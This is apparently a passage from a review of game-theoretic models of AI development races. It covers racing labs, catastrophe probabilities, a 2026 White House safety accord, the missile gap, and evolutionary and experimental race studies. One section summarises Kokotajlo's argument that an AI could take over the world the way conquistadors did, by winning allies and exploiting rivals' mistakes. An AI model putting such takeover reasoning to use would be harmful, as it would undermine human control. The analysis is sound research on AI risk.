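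Labs under a common rule would keep slowing down as long as one more month of delay cut the total hazard by at least r, the monthly discount rate. A lab racing for itself stops slowing down much earlier, when the reduction from another month falls to

N·r + κ(N − 1)w,

where N is the number of labs and w is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month and a prize that makes up half the stake, this is 0.75 + 7.5 = 8.25 percent, or 33 times as much.

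The N·r term is larger than r because each lab counts only a third of the danger that its speed creates. The remaining term comes from the contest to be first, in which a lab that speeds up takes some of its rivals' chances of winning. This is worth a lot to that lab but adds nothing for the three as a group, because one of them will win in any case. At racing speed, one more month of delay by all three labs would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent, and no lab finds its part of that delay worthwhile.

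| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs race, but each counts all the danger its own research adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Each lab chooses for itself, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds every lab | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The gap between racing and a common rule is 69 percentage points. It has two causes, the contest to be first and labs' failure to count all the danger they add. The contest's share of the gap depends on which cause Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the gap. If labs already count all the danger they add, removing the contest lowers it from 33 to 5.8 percent, which is 39 percent of the gap. The average is 65 percent. The order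 matters because the causes multiply. A lab that counts only a third of the danger will accept three times as much of it for the same chance at the prize.

A common rule limiting capability research to 0.06 percent of the labs' computing power would nearly stop that research, and progress would continue mainly because their computing power doubles every six months. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff by only a year, the takeoff would last 30 months and the probability of catastrophe would still be 47 percent. The rule also serves only the labs' combined interests, leaving out the public's losses in a catastrophe and its gains from better AI.

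In Gan's model, as in that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more competitors usually make a race more dangerous. Two labs would finish in 28 months, with a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. Four or five would spend all they could on capability and finish in under 15 months, with an 81 percent chance of catastrophe.

The two papers differ on what one careful company could achieve. UChicago Harris reports that if a company can convincingly commit to going slowly, its competitors should slow down as well. In Gan's model, when one lab alone adopts the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research only from 50 to 35 percent of computing power. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as a common rule would bring. When labs are nearly equal, rivals even respond to a little restraint by speeding up if the prize is small compared with what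 each lab has without it.

Labs would also slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their discoveries immediately, since none of them could then get ahead. In *Racing to the Precipice*, information makes a race more dangerous because a lab that knows a rival is close may cut corners to win. Sharing discoveries would have the opposite effect, because it would remove the lead that a lab could gain by cutting corners. By the same logic, a lab that truly expected diffusion to erase any lead would have much less reason to hurry. Gan warns that delays in publishing, secret research and foreign rivals would all weaken the effect.

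### What the assumed speed does to the result

Gan inferred the contest sensitivity rather than measuring it. He assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research and calculated how sensitive the contest would have to be to make that choice rational. The 18-month takeoff and the 75 percent catastrophe probability come from an example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. At that speed, another month of delay would reduce the hazard by 8.3 percent. Impatience and the uncounted danger could explain why labs ignore a reduction of 0.75 percent, so he attributed the rest to the contest.

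The calculation therefore shows how much labs must value the prize if they are rational, believe they are in great danger and have no other reason to hurry. It can't show that the prize is why they hurry. If a lab races because it thinks it is safer than its competitors, or because it fears China, the model still attributes its speed to the contest.

Labs might also race because they think the danger is smaller. When Gan lowers the catastrophe probability at full speed to 25 percent, a common rule reduces it to 3.8 percent. Removing the contest explains 69 percent of that smaller gap if this change is made first and 20 percent if it is made second. The average is 44 percent, so in this case the danger that each lab imposes on the others matters more than the prize.

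If the risk is below about 11.8 percent, impatience and the uncounted danger are enough to push labs past the assumed speed, even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5 to 10 percent, so a lab that agreed with the median researcher would race in this model even if speed had no effect on the prize. He argues that the right figure should be higher because the model is about a takeoff at full speed, which is more dangerous than AI development in general. But a lab that believed the lower figure would act on it.

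The length of the takeoff also matters. If it lasts less than about 13 months at full speed, no value of the contest sensitivity makes the assumed level of research an equilibrium. With the sensitivity kept at 0.075, labs facing a takeoff of nine or 12 months spend as much as they can on capability. Spending longer at each dangerous stage adds more risk when the danger is packed into fewer months, so slowing down is less attractive.

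### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a pact on self-regulation. Mascellino (2026) describes its four layers of controls and audits in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether they could help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, followed by an outside auditor. An independent board committee should then make sure the company fixes any problems.

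The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. Basu reports that Trump called it "morally binding", that his adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, and that Amodei called it only "a start". The accord mentions that future laws might include the same steps.

The accord does not limit how fast a company may develop AI. In Gan's model, the race therefore stays as fast as before, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up. The audits could still lower the risk by making labs do more safety research. If every lab raised its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. The labs would stop serving customers and use the remaining 75 percent for capability, which would undo part of the benefit. With the same amount of safety research and a common rule on speed, the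 probability would be 4.1 percent.

Labs also speed up when safety research becomes more productive. If they learned 25 percent more from each month of it, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent at an unchanged speed. But they would respond by increasing capability research from 50 to 61 percent of computing power, so the probability would fall only to 66 percent.

The model may slightly understate how much the accord would slow companies, because fixing a problem that an auditor finds takes time. An auditor with the power to stop a training run could slow a company a good deal, but the accord doesn't give auditors that power. Writing its four layers into law would make the audits compulsory but still leave each company free to choose its speed. The companies could not easily add a speed limit themselves. Gan notes that even the regular meetings they have agreed to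 hold to set safety standards may raise concerns under competition law.

### If the prize were smaller or ended sooner

Gan's model gives the most direct estimate of what a smaller prize would do. He keeps the contest sensitivity unchanged and reduces the prize from half of what is at stake to a quarter, which makes it one third as large if the rest of the stakes stay the same. The labs then cut capability research from 50 to 8 percent of computing power, the takeoff lasts 29 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent. Halving the contest sensitivity, so that a head start matters less, has almost the same effect.

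A temporary lead would be a smaller prize than a permanent one, by an amount that depends on the racer's patience. If being ahead is worth the same amount every year, a lead of 13 or 14 years is worth a third of a permanent one at Gan's discount rate of about 3 percent a year. At 10 percent, a four-year lead is worth that much. A 20-year lead is worth 45 percent of a permanent one at the lower rate and 86 percent at the higher. A patient government might therefore slow down considerably if it stopped believing in a permanent leader. A company whose investors want their money back soon would care much less, because it would get most of the prize's value in the first few years.

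Companies could also shrink the prize. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) add a promise to the model in *Racing to the Precipice*: every company agrees to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. The promise reduces enmity, since the losers care less about who wins when much of the money goes to causes they value. If companies pledge half their winnings and value the donations 60 percent as much as their own profits, an enmity of 0.8 falls to 0.5, and with a lead of 0.3 the chance of disaster falls from 62.5 to 40 percent. Bova and colleagues find that companies often do better by joining such an agreement, particularly when the race is dangerous.

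Their main worry is whether the winner would keep a promise to share the prize. They note that the winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings, and a permanent leader would be the hardest to hold to a promise. A promise to share is therefore least believable when the fear of losing is greatest. The share would also have to be large. In the example above for Tan's model, the follower would need about 47 percent of the prize before the players waited as long as their joint interests required.

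Some of the pressure to race would remain even if the prize no longer depended on speed. In Gan's main case, the labs would still face a 12 percent probability of catastrophe, twice the probability under a common rule, because each would ignore the danger it imposed on the others. Liability could reduce this, but Tan calculates that a company would have to put up twice one player's loss in a catastrophe before deploying. He accepts that no company or government could afford that for a global disaster.

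Sharing the prize wouldn't remove the saviour premium either. Suppose Tan's two players agree to share the prize equally, but each thinks its own AGI has a 60 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 50 percent. With the other numbers as before, each expects −60 from deploying first and −75 from letting its rival do so, so both still rush. If each thought the other's AGI was as likely to be safe as its own, letting the rival go first would be worth −50 and both would rather wait. Credible evidence about a rival's precautions could therefore slow a race even when sharing the prize doesn't. The White House Accord's audits might provide such evidence, but the accord doesn't require companies to publish the results.

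## What happens when rivals misjudge each other

Published audits would correct mistaken beliefs about how careful a rival is. But racers can also be wrong about who is ahead, whether a rival has stopped or ever would, and how long the winner would stay ahead.

### Mistakes about who is ahead

In the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival can keep its safety level at 0.3 without falling behind, so the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If it overestimates the rival and thinks it is only 0.1 ahead, it cuts its safety level to 0.1 and the chance rises to 90 percent. If it underestimates the rival and thinks it is 0.5 ahead, it chooses a safety level of 0.5. A rival that notices the mistake can overtake it by cutting its own safety level to just under 0.2, and the chance of disaster is then 80 percent.

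Overestimating a rival doesn't always make a racer hurry. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn more about a dangerous technology over time. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A state with little chance of winning waits. A state that is behind but still has a good chance may deploy its most powerful version at once, accepting the full risk, if it badly wants to avoid losing. If it caught up first, it could deploy something equally powerful more safely. The paper compares this to a running race, in which the runners most tempted to take a shortcut are behind, but not hopelessly.

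This model assumes that both states know who is ahead. A state that wrongly thought it was slightly behind would have the same reason to gamble as one that really was, but if it thought it was hopelessly behind, it might give up. Exaggerating one's own strength is therefore a risky way to discourage a rival, because the effect depends on how far behind the rival thinks it is.

### When it is safer to know

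It might seem that rivals would race more safely if they could see each other's position. *Racing to the Precipice* usually implies the opposite. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, show that this result depends on the assumption that the higher score always wins. In their model, a state's chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m × (its score − its rival's score))),

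where a score is again capability minus safety. The number m is the decisiveness of the race. When m is near zero, luck decides the winner, and when m is very large, the smallest lead does.

When states reveal their capabilities, they compete less if one turns out to be far ahead, because the follower has little hope of winning and the leader has little to fear. But if they turn out to be close, they drop their precautions. When capabilities are secret, a weak state goes on taking risks because it doesn't know it is too far behind to win, and a strong state doesn't know its lead is large enough for it to be careful.

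In the main example, capabilities range from 0 to 1.44 and enmity is 0.9. Openness makes the race safer if m is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. Openness is therefore harmful in this example only when cutting corners almost guarantees victory over an equally capable rival, since at 6 a state that drops every precaution beats a fully careful one 99.8 percent of the time.

It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an earlier draft of the same work, suggests that it would be decisive if progress came mostly from running known algorithms on more computers, because the side with more computers could expect to win. If nobody knows which algorithms will work, luck matters more. By this reasoning, publishing capabilities becomes more dangerous as the remaining steps become clearer,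 which is also when each side most wants to know how far the other has progressed.

The model can also include disasters caused by the loser's AI. This possibility makes the race more dangerous, partly because losers tend to be the weaker states that took more risks, and partly because each side can rely on the other's precautions instead of taking its own.

### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev declared that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". They weren't, but the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. Emery-Xu and colleagues think Khrushchev hoped that the United States would believe it was far behind and give up. Instead it sped up its own programme. In 1961 American officials learned that the Soviet Union had four such missiles, while the United States had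 40.

The mistake helped to start the build-up, which continued after officials learned the truth. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles, most of them built after that discovery. By then there were presumably other reasons to continue the programme, so a false belief about a rival may do lasting damage even if it is corrected within a few years.

The atomic bomb project also began with an overestimate of a rival. Albert Einstein, who had urged Franklin Roosevelt to act, said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build a bomb. If Rendall and colleagues are right that China is not racing towards superintelligence, Americans who want to hurry because they fear China are making a similar mistake.

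States have also started races after underestimating a rival. President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. The Hoover Institution (2026) describes China's unveiling of DeepSeek in 2025 as a similar shock to American policymakers, who had assumed that China couldn't produce competitive AI at scale.

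Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with the missile and satellite races and with South Africa's secret nuclear weapons, which didn't start a race because rivals didn't know how far the programme had got. These cases fit the model less well than the researchers suggest. For example, they classify South Africa as close behind a capable leader, though it built only six bombs and never came near matching either superpower. The missile gap is better evidence, because historians know what each side believed and what was true.

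### How far two rational firms would go

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an agreement would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes both men and examines what stops such companies from coordinating. They start with the case most favourable to coordination, in which each firm sees immediately when the other stops and there is common knowledge of rationality (both firms are rational, both know this, both know that they both know it, and so on). They then drop these two assumptions in turn.

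In one model, two firms advance their technology at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can't start again. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Developing the technology can cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits for good. The hazard rate, the chance of disaster per unit of time, depends only on the more advanced firm's technology. Once both firms have stopped, the danger is over and each keeps earning from what it has built.

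A firm that continues for another moment raises all its future profits by some percentage, but risks losing them all. It therefore wants to continue as long as its profits grow faster than the hazard rate. How fast they grow depends on what its rival does, which is why there are two bounds.

The lower bound on how far the technology advances is the point at which a monopolist, a firm whose rival never got started, would stop. Fudenberg and Koh assume that further progress is at least as valuable to a firm, in percentage terms, when its rival is more advanced. The last firm still developing therefore has at least as much reason to continue as the monopolist would.

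The upper bound is the point at which an imaginary firm would stop. At every moment, this firm believes that its rival has just stopped improving its technology, so it expects to pull ahead by continuing. The rival actually keeps pace and the gain never comes, but the firm keeps making the same mistake. Because it always overestimates the rewards of continuing, no real firm could have a good reason to continue once this one thinks the danger is too great.

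Real firms stop by the upper bound because each can see the other. If one firm stops there, the other faces a rival whose technology really is frozen, as the imaginary firm assumed. The imaginary firm's calculation then applies, so the other firm does best to stop too. Each firm knows the other would follow, so neither has to fear stopping alone.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, profits grow at a rate of 0.3 if both firms advance together. The hazard rate starts at 0.2 and rises as the technology advances. A number γ measures how strongly each firm's market share depends on being ahead. If the rival were frozen at the same level, a firm's profits would grow at 0.3 + γ/2 instead of 0.3. Their formulas give these results:

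| γ | Lower bound | Chance of disaster by then | Upper bound | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 22% | 1.0 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 45% | 2.5 | 58% |
| 1 | 1.9 | 44% | 3.5 | 78% |

In every row, the two firms would do best collectively by stopping at 1.0. When γ is 1, each could still gain by continuing alone until 3.5, so up to that point they face something like a prisoner's dilemma. Beyond 3.5, each wants to stop if the other does, so the race becomes a stag hunt, and perfect observation lets both firms stop. Rational firms with perfect information can run a 78 percent risk of disaster before they stop. Mistakes and secrecy add to that risk, but most of it would remain without them.

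### When a stop goes unnoticed

Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. The detection rate is 1 divided by the average delay. During the delay, the firm can't tell whether its rival is still racing. AI companies would have the same difficulty, because a company that has stopped and one that is training in secret both release nothing new.

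To isolate the effect of slow news, they use an example in which both firms should stop immediately. The discount rate is r = 0.1 and the hazard rate is λ = 1, so a disaster comes after one unit of time on average. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of α = 0.5, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of β = 0.25. As a multiple of current profit, each course of action is worth:

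| What happens | Value |
|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 10 |
| Both race until disaster | 1.18 |
| One stops and the other never notices | 0.74 |
| One stops and the other notices after 15 units of time on average | 1.18 |
| One stops and the other notices after 2 units on average | 3.24 |

Stopping alone is costly at first. The firm that stops gives up its own growth and loses customers to a rival that still exposes both to disaster. It gains only if the rival notices and stops in time. The detection rate at which stopping alone is worth as much as racing is

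rα ÷ (λ − α + β) = 0.05 ÷ 0.75 = 1/15.

If detection is slower than this, a firm that expects its rival to race until it sees the firm stop does better by racing too. If both firms expect this, both race until disaster, and neither can gain by changing its plan alone. Both stopping at once remains an equilibrium, so slow detection makes disaster possible but not certain.

The critical rate is surprisingly low. At that rate, a stop takes 15 units of time to detect on average, so the rival has only a one-in-16 chance of noticing it before a disaster. Stopping is worth the risk at any faster rate because the reward is so large. Less patient firms would need better odds. If r were 0.5, the critical delay would fall from 15 units to 3, and the chance of noticing in time would have to be at least one in four.

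Above the critical rate, every equilibrium in this example ends with both firms stopping. They may not stop immediately, because each would prefer the other to stop first. More generally, Fudenberg and Koh find that when news travels fast enough, the technology passes the upper bound roughly in proportion to the average delay, because a firm gains little by outlasting its rival and both lose a lot if they keep racing.

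### When the rival might never stop

In the earlier versions of the model, each firm was certain that its rival would respond sensibly to a stop. In the last version, each firm may face a "crazy" rival that never stops. Trust is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational. Fudenberg and Koh keep the same numbers and express trust as odds, which the table below converts into percentages.

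| Average time to notice a stop | Every equilibrium is a race to ruin | Stopping and racing are both equilibria | Every equilibrium gives two rational firms some chance of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units | Trust below 7% | 7% to 30% | Above 30% |
| 2 units | Trust below 9% | 9% to 17% | Above 17% |
| Half a unit | Trust below 8% | Never | Above 8% |
| None | Trust below 5% | Never | Above 5% |

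With low trust, two rational firms race until disaster even though each would stop if it were sure the other would too. Suppose two firms have agreed to stop on a certain date, with an average delay of two units. For a firm with 5 percent trust, keeping the agreement has an expected value of 1.20, while racing on until it can confirm that its rival has stopped has an expected value of 1.39. Both firms therefore break the agreement, and neither ever sees the other stop. At 20 percent trust, keeping the agreement is worth 2.59 and waiting for confirmation is worth 2.03, so both stop.

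Both firms in the first case are rational and neither has miscalculated, but doubt about the other's rationality is enough to make a rational firm race. Transparency cannot remove the problem entirely, because a crazy rival keeps developing even if it sees the other firm stop. The firm that stopped still faces the same disaster, and it earns less in the meantime than if it had kept racing.

With moderate trust, an agreed stop can work, but neither firm wants to stop first. If each expects the other to race, both race. With high trust, a firm would rather stop alone than join an endless race, which limits how likely that race can be. The limit is weak just above the high-trust threshold and gets stricter as trust rises. At 50 percent trust and a delay of two units, the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most 4 percent.

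These low thresholds depend on how dangerous the technology is. If the hazard rate were 0.6 instead of 1, racing would be less dangerous and cooperation would need more trust. With an average delay of four units, firms would always race if trust were below 34 percent, and stopping first would be worthwhile only if trust reached 63 percent.

Even when a firm trusts its rival enough for stopping to make sense, the world can remain in great danger. A crazy firm never stops, so disaster is certain unless both firms are rational. If each actually has a 50 percent chance of being rational, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one isn't. Each would have to be about 95 percent likely to be rational for there to be a 90 percent chance that neither is crazy.

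A government may also refuse to stop without being crazy in the ordinary sense, because it thinks the technology is safe or expects to rule the world if it wins. To its opponent, it is the same as Fudenberg and Koh's crazy firm. Politicians who describe a rival as fanatical or incapable of keeping a promise therefore reduce the trust that cooperation needs, and if they are wrong, they may cause the race they say is unavoidable.

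### Why faster detection can make cooperation harder

Faster detection should help, and when firms are certain of each other it does. When they aren't, it can destroy cooperation before restoring it. Fudenberg and Koh's example has odds of 0.09, or trust of about 8 percent. These are the values of a firm's options at that level:

| Average time to notice a stop | Stop on an agreed date | Race until the rival's stop is confirmed | Stop first | Race forever |
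|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 unit | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| One third of a unit | 1.51 | 1.79 | 1.27 | 1.18 |

With a confirmation delay of four units, a firm does better by stopping on the agreed date than by waiting for confirmation, because waiting means an average of four units of dangerous racing. With a delay of one unit, waiting adds little enough danger that both firms wait. Neither receives confirmation, so the agreement collapses, and both keep racing until disaster because stopping first isn't yet worthwhile. When the delay falls to a third of a unit, a firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow quickly, so stopping first becomes better than racing.

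Agreed stops fail once the average delay is shorter than about 2.3 units, and stopping first becomes worthwhile when it is shorter than about 0.56. For two rational firms, an inspection system that cut the delay from three units to one would therefore make cooperation impossible. Cutting it to half a unit would make cooperation possible again, though in the model the chance that they never stop could still be as high as 90 percent.

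This happens only when trust is between about 7 and 12 percent with these numbers, or between 34 and 42 percent if the hazard rate is 0.6. It is a reason to combine inspections with a clear order of who stops first, not to oppose them, since fast detection makes stopping first more attractive and stopping simultaneously less attractive.

Several of the model's assumptions favour cooperation. In the model, the danger ends when the firms stop, whereas a powerful AI might remain dangerous for as long as it existed. If it did, Fudenberg and Koh point out, stopping would give less protection, and firms already living with a high risk would have less to lose by continuing. The model also has only two firms, and neither can secretly resume. If they could restart, the upper bound would no longer hold, although the threat of restarting might persuade a rival to stop earlier.

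### Mistakes that made conquests last

Whether the winner of an AI race stays ahead depends partly on what both sides do next. Kokotajlo's *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* discusses three cases in which a small force quickly conquered a much larger population. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal from 1506 to 1513. Hernán Cortés attacked the Aztec Empire in 1519, and Francisco Pizarro attacked the Inca Empire in the 1530s. Kokotajlo was answering people who thought an AI could take over the world only if it was stronger than everyone else combined.

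He argues that the invaders' weapons were better, but not overwhelmingly so. Their guns took two minutes to reload, many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth, and their enemies nearly wiped them out several times. In his view, "military takeover is a diplomatic process". The invaders won a battle, gained allies from it, and fought the next one with their help. By his account, native allies made up 98 percent of Cortés's army.

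The defeated rulers made serious mistakes. Moctezuma let Cortés into the Aztec capital, where Cortés took him prisoner. Thirteen years later the Inca ruler Atahualpa accepted an invitation to meet Pizarro, left most of his army outside the town and was captured in an ambush. A reader of Kokotajlo's talk, citing Jared Diamond, suggested that the Spaniards succeeded by doing things outside their opponents' experience. Others thought practice made the difference, because the Spaniards had already made first contact with many peoples and the Incas had not.

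The Incas also responded late. Manco Inca, whom Pizarro had installed as a puppet ruler, did not besiege the Spaniards in Cuzco until 1536, when they already had reinforcements and local allies. His successors held out in the mountains until 1572 but never recovered the empire. Japan faced a large technological gap in the 1850s too, but avoided conquest by rapidly adopting Western industry and weapons.

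Critics have objected that disease explains much more than cunning does. Smallpox killed huge numbers of people in the Americas, including many who would have organised a defence. In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo expected disease to have mattered in Peru mainly because it reduced the number of native troops and started a civil war. He replies to the critics that disease didn't help Afonso, and reading several histories hasn't changed his overall view. But a society that loses most of its people may also lose its ability to coordinate, so counting only the lost soldiers could understate the effect of disease.

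Another objection is that "the losers" belonged to more than one side. The Tlaxcalans, who fought the Aztecs alongside Cortés, received better treatment than other peoples after the conquest. Given what they knew, joining him may have been a reasonable choice. Many such choices left Spain in control of the region, an outcome few of its allies wanted. Smaller countries could benefit a leader in AI in the same way by each accepting a good offer from it, even if none of them misjudged its own interests.

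Mistakes therefore explain how the conquests began better than why some of them lasted. Afonso's rivals kept their populations and could buy or copy his weapons, and the Dutch took Malacca, one of his most important ports, from Portugal in 1641. In Mexico and Peru, disease and divisions among Spain's opponents prevented a recovery, and Spanish rule lasted about three centuries. Even that lead wasn't permanent, since Mexico became independent in 1821. But the Aztec Empire never came back, so a temporary leader can permanently defeat a rival.

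Winners also make mistakes. American silver made Spain rich, but it also caused inflation, and Philip II still defaulted on his debts several times. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk, one participant noted that the Mongols conquered far more people than other premodern empires, then split in a war of succession within a generation. An AI leader could waste its position by selling rivals what they lacked, deploying a system it couldn't control, or starting a war it wrongly expected to win.

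The precedents apply to AI only loosely. A modern follower has spies, satellites and often nuclear weapons, and has heard warnings about superintelligence for years. It is less likely than Atahualpa was to be surprised by an unfamiliar enemy, although a superintelligence might do things no government has considered.

### Treating a temporary prize as permanent

Racers can also be wrong about the prize itself, and treat a lead that rivals will eventually close as if it were permanent.

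The LessWrong model shows how much believing in a permanent lead can matter. As before, a permanent lead is worth 1 and a catastrophe costs 9, but suppose the lead is actually temporary and worth a third as much. The race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the probability of catastrophe rises above 10 percent for a permanent lead, or 3.6 percent for a temporary one. If the probability is 6 percent, a government that believes the lead is permanent expects to gain 0.40 by racing alone, but would actually lose 0.23 on average. Two such governments would race when both could have held back, and each would lose an average of 0.54.

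Convincing only one government that the lead was temporary wouldn't stop the race, because its rival would race regardless. The government would expect −0.54 from racing and −0.85 from holding back, so it would race too. It would also need to convince its rival that the lead was temporary, and the rival might suspect a trick to gain time to catch up.

Believing in a permanent prize has a similar effect on Fudenberg and Koh's firms. If γ is actually 0.5 but both firms think it is 1, they may stop at 3.5 instead of 2.5, which raises the chance of disaster from 58 to 78 percent. The belief could also start a war. Katzke and Futerman warn that a follower might attack to prevent a decisive advantage, and a follower that mistakenly expected one would have the same reason to attack.

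A government that mistakes a permanent lead for a temporary one can lose more than a government that makes the opposite mistake. It may hold back in the hope that its rival will too. If the rival races anyway, the government loses 1.48 rather than the 0.54 it would have lost by also racing. A government that is unsure whether the lead would be permanent has to weigh the two mistakes. At a catastrophe probability of 6 percent, racing alone has a positive expected value if the government puts the probability of a permanent lead above about 36 percent.

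## How people and AI models behave in simulated races

Most race models calculate each side's best response to its rivals. Some researchers instead assume that developers copy whoever is succeeding. Others put people and AI models into a simulated race and record what happens.

### Developers that copy success

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) model a population of 100 developers that race in pairs for a prize, B. Winning takes W rounds at a speed of 1. In each round, a developer chooses SAFE, which costs a little and advances it at that speed, or UNSAFE, which costs nothing extra and advances it at a higher speed, s. An unsafe developer may suffer a private setback that wipes out all its earnings. The chance is p for a developer that is always unsafe, and half of p for one that is unsafe half the time. The two developers also share some income from ordinary AI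 products each round.

Each developer follows a fixed rule: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means starting safe and then copying the opponent's last move. From time to time a developer compares its results with another's and may adopt the other's rule. The probability that it switches is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (the other's payoff − its own payoff))),

where β measures how strongly success attracts imitators. Nobody has to predict what a rival will do, so the model doesn't need common knowledge of rationality.

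In a short race the prize matters far more than the income from each round. Measured in units of B ÷ W, two safe developers each earn 0.5 per round, and two unsafe ones each earn 0.5 × s × (1 − p). If only one is unsafe, it earns s × (1 − p) and the other gets nothing. Safety is therefore better for the whole population when

p > 1 − 1/s.

But safety spreads only if it does better on average against a mixture of safe and unsafe opponents, which requires

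0.5 > 1.5 × s × (1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/(3s).

| Speed of unsafe development | Unsafe play spreads and benefits developers | Unsafe play spreads and harms developers | Safe play spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | p below 33% | 33% to 78% | above 78% |
| 2 | p below 50% | 50% to 83% | above 83% |
| 3 | p below 67% | 67% to 89% | above 89% |

At a speed of 1.5 and a risk of 60 percent, the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, so unsafe play spreads. At the same speed and a risk of 70 percent, they form a stag hunt, but unsafe play still spreads because an unsafe developer earns 0.34 on average against an even mixture of safe and unsafe opponents, while a safe one earns 0.25. Copying can therefore lead a population to the worse of two equilibria without anyone deciding to race.

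In a long race, the income from each round matters more than the prize, and developers can be more cautious than is best for them as a group. Suppose inspectors catch unsafe development half the time, and customers then give all their business to a safe rival. With the costs and income that Han and colleagues use, developers would collectively earn more from unsafe play whenever the risk of a setback was below 33 percent, yet safe play spreads at any level of risk. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking. But they measure social welfare by the developers' average payoff. They find similar results when a setback also hurts the other racers, but they leave out effects on people outside the race, so the model can't show that unsafe AI would be good for the public.

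### Networks of developers

In the original model, any developer can race any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) limits which developers compete with each other. When each developer competed only with its four neighbours on a grid, unsafe play spread almost as widely as before. It became much less common in networks where a few developers competed with many others and most competed with only a few. When races were short, the best-connected developers tended to play safe, and others copied them. Forcing a small number of the best-connected developers to be safe made the rest safer too.

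The benefit of varied networks nearly disappeared when Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of competitors. The benefit depends on others copying well-connected developers, which earn more because they take part in more races. In long races, varied networks also sometimes increased unsafe play where safety would have been better. The leading AI companies number about half a dozen and all compete with one another, so they resemble the original model more than a network of a thousand firms.

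### Whether copying leaves out strategy

In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft about sharing technology to prevent races, Stafford and Trager (2022) object that the evolutionary approach "does not model the actors' strategic choices". They think it assumes that natural selection can weed out unsafe developers. They add that new technologies always carry some risk and that failures affect other players.

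The main point of this objection stands, because no developer in the model can look ahead, make a threat or sign an agreement. But developers following the conditionally safe rule do react to a rival, and selection in the model often favours unsafe developers instead of eliminating them.

Evolutionary models suit ordinary competition between product releases better than a final sprint to superintelligence, because copying takes time and examples. A company can see a competitor profit from releasing models early and do the same, but it won't have several finished races to superintelligence to learn from before choosing how to run its own.

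### A race for a prize of £2

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned the model into an online game to see how people behave in such a race (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*). They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 finished. Each person ran an imaginary company against one anonymous competitor.

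A safe move advanced the company by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5. If both played safe, each earned 1 point for the round, and if both played unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever had advanced further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

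Only the winner, or both players in a tie, could suffer a setback, which took away the prize and everything earned along the way. Its probability was

maximum risk × share of rounds played unsafe,

and the maximum was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A winner who had been unsafe in half the rounds in the 60 percent group therefore had a 30 percent chance of losing everything. The loser kept the points from each round.

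If players had to make the same choice in every round, their expected points would be:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe player | Both unsafe | Safe against an unsafe player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 |

At 10 percent, racing is better whatever the other player does, and two players who race do slightly better than two who play safe. At 60 and 90 percent, the game is a stag hunt.

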